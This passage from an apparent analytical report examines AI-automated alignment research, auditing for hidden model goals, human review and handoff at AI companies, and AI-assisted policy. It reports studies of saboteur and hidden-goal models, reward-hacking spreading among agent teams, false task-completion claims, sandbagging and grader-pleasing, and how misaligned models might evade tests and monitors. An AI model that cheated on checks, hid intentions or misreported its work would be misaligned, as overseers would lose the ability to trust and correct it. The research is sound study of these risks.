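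In the final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to help align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

This supports the hope that each generation of AI could align the next, but the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch index, less than half the gain from doubling efficiency. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training has to deal with problems the audit didn't measure, such as political bias.

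People again chose the faults and the benchmarks. Each fault needed several benchmarks, because when the agents worked on only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also worry about faults that appear only when an AI works for days, because each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In that case s/c would fall just as the remaining problems got harder.

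### Searching for hidden faults

Companies also need to find faults that nobody has described yet. To test whether agents can do this, researchers train models to misbehave in a particular way and see whether the agents discover it.

In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that investigates a model for a hidden goal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Their agent could make ten guesses about each model.

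| Experiment | Task | Agent alone | With more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Find one model's hidden goal | Succeeded 13% of the time | 42% when many agents combined their findings |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Pick out three saboteurs among five models | Flagged one of the three | A person using the agent's results judged all five correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Name the hidden behaviour | Succeeded 35.5% of the time | 58% with the best auditing tool |

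In the sabotage test, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts containing clear evidence against all three saboteurs, but the overall report and average scores obscured the evidence against two of them. The agent had done nearly all of the searching, but the human auditor still had to read the most suspicious transcripts to find this evidence and reach a verdict. The auditor finished all five models within two hours.

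Those saboteurs made no attempt to hide, but Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. The best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the most resistant models. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent might do better. A more basic limit is that planted faults may not resemble accidental ones, and nobody knows how many accidental faults the agents miss.

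Anthropic already uses such agents on real models. During its audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one agent found behaviours that the company later described in its published assessment. Another agent writes tests for behaviours that researchers specify. In 88% of trial runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and Anthropic has adopted several of these tests.

### Explaining what happens inside a model

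Interpretability research seems well suited to AI agents because its experiments run entirely on computers. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it "a dream problem for research agents". But Tan says that during 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produced.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to review an AI agent's research. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what individual components of a language model do during a simple task, such as working out who received a drink in a sentence. People had already identified the components involved. The agent seemed competitive when Haklay and colleagues compared its explanations with those that human experts had published for six such tasks.

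The comparison turned out to be unreliable. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published answers, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human answers were also doubtful, so an agent could lose marks for being right. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test on 150 passages it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Letting the agent design its own experiments also did not consistently improve on giving Claude a fixed set of results to interpret.

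Later models have produced useful explanations too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports one test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right.

Agents can also improve the tools that interpretability researchers use. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes work on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features. Claude raised a standard accuracy score from 0.88 to 0.97, while a person occasionally added ideas to its task list or removed them. Claude found at least one of the improvements in that person's existing code.

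### Why mathematics is easier to hand over

Some mathematical work no longer needs a person to judge the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected the translation into Lean to take years. The agents took 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 smaller theorems along the way.

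Nobody has to read those 13 million lines, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. People only need to confirm that the agents proved the right theorem and added no assumptions. Checking a proof by hand is much slower. After Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, reviewers worked for two months before one of them exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

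Most safety questions have no such check, because nobody can state precisely what an agent would have to prove. The claim "This model will not deceive people," for example, covers an enormous range of untested situations, and people disagree about what counts as deception. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks AI can suggest precise versions of such vague concerns. But Africa doubts that AI can yet judge whether a version captures the right concern, and in March 2026 did not expect that to change within 18 months.

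Researchers therefore measure something related to safety that they can score. A model may improve on a benchmark without becoming safer in situations the benchmark leaves out. Calculating the weak-to-strong score also requires correct labels, which Wen and colleagues had but kept from the agents. Nobody would have the labels needed to calculate the score for questions that only a superhuman AI could answer.

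Eventually a company needs to judge the model as a whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a research programme that would end with an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. No computer program can check such an estimate. If a company estimates 99% and nothing goes wrong, the true probability could still have been 80%.

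### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says that the company has met this goal. OpenAI defines an intern as an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) notes that the company used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal.

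The published figures show that researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. But the figures measure effort by running time, so eight hours of failed work count as much as eight hours of successful work.

The agents also needed a lot of supervision. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's definition involves even longer tasks of a few days. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

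OpenAI's claim is plausible, because an intern that needs this much direction still fits its definition. But we can learn little from the claim about safety research, because none of the figures separates that from the company's other work. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it hopes will work on alignment as well as capability.

### Can a company steer AI towards alignment research?

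In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company could make its models better at mathematical research but has not made this a priority. It considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent. So companies have some choice about which abilities arrive first.

Pachocki wants developers to direct their increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to slow down when they are not confident that a model is safe. He does not expect redirecting research to be enough by itself, because alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than general intelligence. He adds that current training methods tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, which puts alignment research at a disadvantage.

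In a commentary on the essay, also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving AI look like almost the same technology. He would rather see AI get better at mathematics or medicine. Pachocki's examples partly support the objection, because past progress in alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For instance, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. Even if the skills needed for alignment research and self-improvement can't be separated, a company can still raise s/c by choosing which questions to give its agents.

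### Has safety research become faster?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up safety research. The closest evidence comes from broader surveys and personal accounts. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive dashboard that a project doesn't much need.

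METR gave no separate figure for safety researchers. Its own staff, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. Their estimates may have been more realistic. In an early 2025 study, METR had found that people overestimated AI's effect on how long tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

The gain probably depends on the type of research. One safety researcher found agents dramatically more useful than six months earlier, and expects them to help more with experiments than with conceptual work (*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal when agents create new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This fits with what Chen and colleagues found, since agents may be able to improve a score without human ideas and still need people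 to help decide what to measure.

The experiments don't show how much the agents sped up the research overall, because they measured the agents' time but not the time people spent building the datasets, validating the benchmarks and looking for cheating. Wen and colleagues could understand and verify the agents' ideas much faster than they could have thought of them, but they expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

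A fair test would give similar safety teams the same open questions, let only some use AI, and measure how long each took to reach an answer that independent reviewers accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic could start by publishing separate figures for their safety teams.

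## Could people trust safety research done by AI?

Faster safety research helps only if people can tell whether its conclusions are right. A company might ask its AI systems whether the next model is safe, receive a confident and well-argued report, and act on it. If the report is wrong, people may not find out until the model is running.

### Careless work, flattery and sabotage

The AI might try to do good research but be careless, and its work may look so polished that reviewers miss the mistakes. People make careless mistakes too, but an AI's can be stranger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can see from the file name that it is in a test, and a reviewer may not look for a mistake that no human colleague would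 make. Careless mistakes tend to show up when other people, or a differently trained AI, repeat the work from scratch. A company can also plant errors in finished papers and count how many its reviewers find.

Or training may have taught the AI to please its graders. If developers reward research that graders approve of, the AI will keep making the mistakes graders don't notice. It may favour theories the graders already like, or cheat on whatever test they use. The same paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task 29% of the time. Having another copy repeat the work may not help, since it learned to please the same graders. Developers need to test the AI on questions whose answers don't depend on the graders' opinion, such as research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended. If graders' approval keeps rising while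 the AI does no better on those problems, it is learning to persuade people.

The worst possibility is that the AI wants the research to fail. It could sabotage experiments, or hold back its best ideas, which would leave no error for a reviewer to find. Good work on checkable tasks is weak evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would behave well wherever people could check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that catches accidental bugs may miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. To rule out sabotage, developers need evidence of what the AI is trying to do, from its written reasoning, its internal activity and its behaviour when they stage an opportunity for sabotage. This evidence is getting harder to obtain because models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding misbehaviour.

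The AI Security Institute paper concludes that carelessness and a habit of pleasing graders could be enough, even without sabotage, to convince a company that a dangerous model is safe.

### When checking is easier than doing

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number improved. In sciences such as physics and biology, they rely on experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of eventually agreeing. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people have to decide whether to believe a claim before anyone can test it, so they can only think about it and argue. Safety research includes all three kinds.

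Reducing sycophancy is much harder than checking whether it has been reduced. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied needed many attempts to find a good training method. To check the result, someone can ask the old and new models the same questions, including some from a benchmark the agents never saw, and count how often each model agrees with a user who is wrong. The checker doesn't need to understand the training method. The benchmark might be a poor measure of sycophancy, but people can improve it and repeat the test.

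It is much harder to judge whether a whole body of research shows that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute paper describes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose a company starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. An honest model would always produce the result each paper reports, while a schemer would produce it half the time. If the papers are independent, the ten results together lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

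But all ten may rely on the same theory of what drives an AI's behaviour. Suppose the theory has a one in five chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a schemer would produce all ten results too. The chance of scheming is then about 17%. Every experiment may be sound and every paper may state its uncertainty accurately, so a reviewer who checks the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Someone has to notice the shared theory and estimate how likely it is to be false, which could take as much insight as the research did.

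Other sciences have recovered from errors like this because they had time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and the field gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may not have decades to discover the mistake, or a chance to try again.

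Researchers have two main ideas for making hard checks easier. One is to use AI to help the checker, for example by having two AIs argue opposite sides or by splitting a big question into small ones. Carlsmith suggests testing such methods on questions whose answers are already known. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. But the AI Security Institute paper says that some of the small questions will still need hard judgements. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions, as the ten papers do.

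The other idea is to train an AI on work people can check and hope that it behaves equally well on work they can't. Developers could train it on easy problems, test it on medium ones, and use the results to predict how it will handle hard ones. This works only if the AI isn't deliberately behaving better where people can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth worry that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI that learns from their judgements may only repeat their mistakes. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) calls this problem "garbage-in, garbage-out". Training on checkable work partly addresses it by not rewarding bad judgements directly, but nobody can directly measure how well the training carries over to questions without a known answer.

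### When one agent cheats

A company will use many AI researchers at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Agents in such numbers read and build on each other's work, so a bad habit in one can spread to others.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how easily this happens. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and instructions not to use tricks to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned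 the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheating submission labeled "accepted".

In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence did not cancel the rule against cheating, but many agents behaved as if it had.

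Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

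For a large team of AI safety researchers, the equivalent of the faulty test is any automatic scoring system that gives bad experiments good scores. One of the nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment found a trick for getting such a score, which the researchers disqualified. In a team of thousands, other agents might have built on the trick before anyone checked it. If one agent in 10,000 invents a trick like this, a company with 30,000 agents should expect about three such tricks.

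So a company can't learn how a team will behave by testing one agent alone. It also can't treat agreement among many agents as independent confirmation, because they may have copied each other. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would also help.

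The 94% comes from one model, on tasks where cheating was the only way to pass, so it doesn't estimate how often AIs doing research cheat. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, which may have influenced the other agents partly by showing them how to cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Training can apparently prevent this kind of copying, at least on simple coding tasks with an explicit rule.

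### The case for catching mistakes

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic argues that developers can get through the early stages of AGI without first learning how to align it reliably, as long as they catch their failures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Developers would train a model as well as they could and audit it several times during training, using many different methods. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind training to before the problem began, change something and try again. They would release the model once the warning signs stopped, and keep monitoring it. If the same failure kept coming back, they would change the plan and explain why alignment looked unachievable.

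Bowman bets that this process will end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that gets through it will very probably be aligned. He admits that no single test is reliable enough, but thinks half a dozen good ones together would be. To pass them all, a misaligned AI of roughly human ability would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones, while people regularly spot-checked its work. Bowman adds that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally misaligned models that clearly would have escaped thorough testing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic can't count misaligned models it failed to detect.

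The strongest objection is that the tests may fail together, like the ten papers. Suppose each of six tests catches 70% of misaligned models. If the tests fail independently, a misaligned model passes all six about once in 1,400 attempts. But if there is also a 10% chance that a shared weakness makes every test miss the model, it passes about 10% of the time. Adding more tests with the same weakness barely lowers that rate.

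Trying again after a model fails makes this worse. Suppose that aligned models always pass the tests and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, about 47% are. So after a long series of failures, developers should be more suspicious of a model that finally passes, even though that is when they will be most eager to trust it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that the number of safe retries depends on how good and how varied the tests are. Thousands might be safe with excellent versions of every test, but a handful could be too many with only two or three tests.

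Bowman proposes that researchers who know all the tests build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. If they succeed, the tests need work, but even if they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because nobody can try every kind of misaligned model.

Bowman also expects the method to stop working once AI is far better than people at reasoning, because such a system might find ways around the tests that no human attacker would think of. He hopes that by then trustworthy early AGI will be doing much of the safety research. His case is reasonable for the almost-AGI systems that would do that research, provided the tests really differ from one another, but it gives little reassurance about a superintelligence.

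### How far has handoff gone?

Carlsmith points out that people could keep checking an AI's research instead of handing it off, even if the AI matches or surpasses the best human researchers. They might let the AI proceed and step in only when they see a problem.

Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research say companies are handing over three things to AI: carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions.

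AI already does most of the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic adopted, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Review has mostly moved to AI as well. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most one in a million of all the platform's records. At OpenAI, people see between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the records from coding agents. A low share isn't alarming by itself, since most of the work is harmless and monitors may pick out the right cases. But if monitors miss 5% of serious problems and people read only what the monitors flag, at least 5% of serious problems get through, however good the reviewers are.

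People still make most of the important decisions, such as which research to pursue and whether to start a large training run or release a model. Companies have a strong incentive to change this, because people are slow. Anthropic says Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input.

People may lose the ability to judge the work long before they formally give up control, and they can keep signing approvals throughout. First there is too much to read, so they rely on AI to choose and summarise what they see. Later, when AI agents also set the research priorities, people may no longer know what the research is for, which makes a bad result hard to recognise. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time.

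Review can also fail in an emergency. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take nearly two years. The company would presumably find more reviewers, but perhaps not enough in time.

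Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report several measurements to the government. The same measurements would be sensible evidence to demand before a company hands over more:

- **How many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the people.** US airports test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.
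- **How long people take to review a flagged problem and fix it,** including when many arrive at once.
- **How much agents can do without permission,** especially how much compute they can spend on experiments of their own choosing.
- **Which decisions people will always make.** Anthropic has said it may reserve some, but not which ones.
- **How often people reject a bad proposal** that someone has planted among the AI's recommendations.

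Good results would show that people were still checking the work effectively, but not that the AI was aligned. Reviewers who know about the planted flaws may also be more alert than usual. But if a company's reviewers missed most of the planted flaws, the company would have a clear reason not to hand over anything more. Pistillo and colleagues say companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, so there isn't much time to collect the results.

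### Will AI's help be enough?

Paul Christiano thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that people may have to rely on AI to work it out. According to Patel's summary of their interview, he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a way during the intelligence explosion.

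Several approaches together might have better odds of success than any one alone, though the advantage would be smaller if they shared the same weaknesses. Using almost-AGI systems for safety research also requires people to trust their results when there is the least chance to check them. A system that was careless or eager to please could give people a plausible answer that doesn't work.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think a quick solution is likely, even with AI's help. Lifland says that high confidence about alignment is more than a year or two away, even allowing for companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up the research with AI. The project's *AI 2040* therefore recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040.

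A more optimistic case relies on the kind of experiments researchers already do. Carlsmith thinks alignment is unusually well suited to them because researchers can look inside a model, change it and test it again at the speed of a computer, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow. He is cautiously optimistic that many more such experiments, without any major conceptual advance, could produce an AI that people can trust to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That AI could improve the methods for checking conceptual research, which he thinks a safe superintelligence will probably need. Experiments might also make it much less likely that an AI deliberately misleads its testers, even if nobody fully understands why the training works.

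Sceptics answer that experiments need conceptual judgement too. Someone has to decide whether a test of honesty measures honesty, and thousands of agents could run thousands of experiments with the same bad test. The optimists' best experiments would also require powerful models that might be misaligned. Finally, the work would have to succeed before capability research made it obsolete, which depends on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research.

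Part of the disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Suppose excellent experimental research could reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Someone who believes that other countries will build superintelligence anyway might call this a triumph and go ahead. Lifland would not, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is far from high confidence in safety. The argument could also continue after AI finds a method that works, because people might be unable to tell that it does.

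## Could AI help institutions respond faster?

Governments could use AI to respond faster, as well as to speed up safety research. The government in the earlier example needs 15 months to respond but has only 12. If AI saved it four months of analysis and paperwork, it would be ready in time even if nobody slowed AI development.

### Which stages could AI shorten?

AI can already do much of the reading, calculating and writing in a government's response, but it can't cast a legislator's vote or make a rival country trust an inspector.

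| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that there is a problem | Gathering evidence, analysing incidents, forecasting | Persuading a majority that the evidence is sound |
| Choosing a measure | Comparing options and predicting their effects | Deciding who should bear the costs |
| Authorising it | Drafting laws, finding terms that several countries could accept | Votes, elections, notice periods and court challenges |
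| Building the capacity | Writing technical standards and inspection software | Hiring people, building and installing equipment |
| Taking effect | Searching records for violations | Getting companies to change what they do |

Suppose analysis and drafting take up 5 of the 15 months the government needs to respond, and AI does them ten times as fast. The response then takes 10.5 months, which is soon enough. But even a faster AI wouldn't shorten the other 10 months, so the response would still come far too late if faster capability research cut the available time to 3 months.

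Some of the remaining delay comes from rules that people could change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, gives an example from 2020. US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even if an AI wrote the announcement in seconds, regulators would still have to wait out the notice period unless people shortened it.

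AI might save more time in international negotiations. A country may refuse to reveal how advanced its AI projects are because that would weaken its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate with access to its secrets. The delegates would work out a deal, report only its terms and erase everything else. Similar technology could check that a country was keeping its promises without exposing its other secrets, which could make inspections cheaper. In Gan's model, halving the cost of inspections makes a pause last until about month 32 instead of month 19.

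Both countries would first have to trust the delegates, the computers they ran on and the data they received. That takes testing and access to each other's sites, so the work has to start well before the talks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy paper recommends that the United States develop technology for verifying agreements and prepare "break-glass" plans for crises. Clark compares current American policy to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

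### Why research could outrun decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up decisions. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. Total research effort would therefore grow far faster once AI's contribution is about as large as people's. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

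To show what that would be like, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. In that decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Even if events came ten times as fast, people would need as long as they do now to learn, argue and change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If people and institutions also moved ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner.

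The forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade is open to doubt, because many technologies need slow physical experiments. But even a threefold speed-up would give governments three years' worth of new technology to deal with every year. Governments can sometimes act within days, as they did in the 2008 bank rescue, but that took most of the attention of the officials involved. Handling several such emergencies at once would be much harder.

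### Which problems can wait for better AI?

One response to this argument is that people should work only on alignment, because other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems for us.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, extra work searching for them by hand has limited value. By their test, a problem can wait if AI that can help solve it will arrive before the problem does and before any good opportunity to solve it disappears.

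They give several reasons why some problems fail the test:

- **The danger may come before the help.** A small group could seize a country with moderately capable AI. A later superintelligence might know how to restore democracy, but the group would control it.
- **Some steps take years.** People have to negotiate treaties, train officials and wait for elections. The next US president takes office in January 2029, which may be after a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives.
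- **Early rules tend to last.** The last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Sharing is easier to agree on before anyone has won.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

People can't leave the problem of losing control of AI to a superintelligence, because they need to know how to align one before they can safely rely on it. They also need working inspections before a race becomes too close to stop. Rules for advanced nanotechnology can mostly wait, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in the process.

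The test requires a guess about what AI will be able to do and when. A government that prepares unnecessarily wastes some money and attention. Wrongly waiting for AI to help is a worse mistake, because the government may not get a second chance.

### How well does AI forecast?

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that expert forecasters did better than the best language models. AI has been catching up since then. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, so most of the regular entrants still did better.

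By July the best AI systems may have matched expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports this for the institute's own benchmark, but some of the benchmark's questions come with a current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either, so a system could do well on these questions by copying the price.

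Better forecasts could help institutions recognize a danger sooner. If a forecast convinced the government in the example four months earlier, the government would have 16 months for a response that takes 15. AI forecasts are also cheap enough that officials could request them for dozens of versions of a law. Politicians who distrust each other's experts might accept forecasts from an AI with a long public record of accuracy.

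But most tournament questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, resolve within months. Doing well on them is weak evidence that an AI can predict whether a new kind of system will escape human control. Nobody can score that forecast until it is too late to use it. A more accurate forecast also won't change what a government does unless it moves the estimated risk across the level at which the government would act. Officials who would act only on a 50% risk will do nothing whether the forecast is 20% or 35%.

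Past trends can also mislead forecasters when AI changes the trend. Computer Weekly reported that early in 2026 FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 60,000 newly published software flaws that year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000. By June the forecast had risen to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The count passed 100,000 in mid-November.

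### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Software security is an example of AI speeding up the discovery of problems more than the response to them. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and uses AI to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports many of them to maintainers, the programmers who look after open-source projects. Anthropic's public dashboard showed these totals on 2 November:

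| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| AI reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checks it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers, with or without that check | 5,087 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |

VulnCheck's count looks worse. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 fixes include some that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone.

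AI has been flagging possible software flaws much faster than maintainers have been fixing them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September. Over the next eight weeks, AI flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and maintainers fixed about 200. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix everything Anthropic had already reported.

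Maintainers won't need to act on every report, because many are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 25 Anthropic reports they assessed and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But someone still had to read the 19 bad reports. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and since October it has let maintainers ask for reports it hasn't checked, which moves more of the review to them.

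The surge has done less harm than the totals suggest. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so most of the backlog may never matter. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

Even if attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, though, they exploit more of them as the total grows. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in attacks rose 37%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and attack anyone who hasn't installed them yet. Releasing a fix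 quickly can therefore increase the danger for users who are slow to install it.

Some organisations now respond much faster. Hinton says Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, moved to a two-week update cycle. These companies have paid staff and can change their own software without asking anyone. A government trying to restrain AI developers is in a weaker position because it must get other organisations to act.

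Defenders can also ignore thousands of minor flaws and fix the few that attackers use. This works less well against loss of control, where a single failure could be enough and there may be no earlier attacks to show which problem is urgent.

### Would people give away their judgement?

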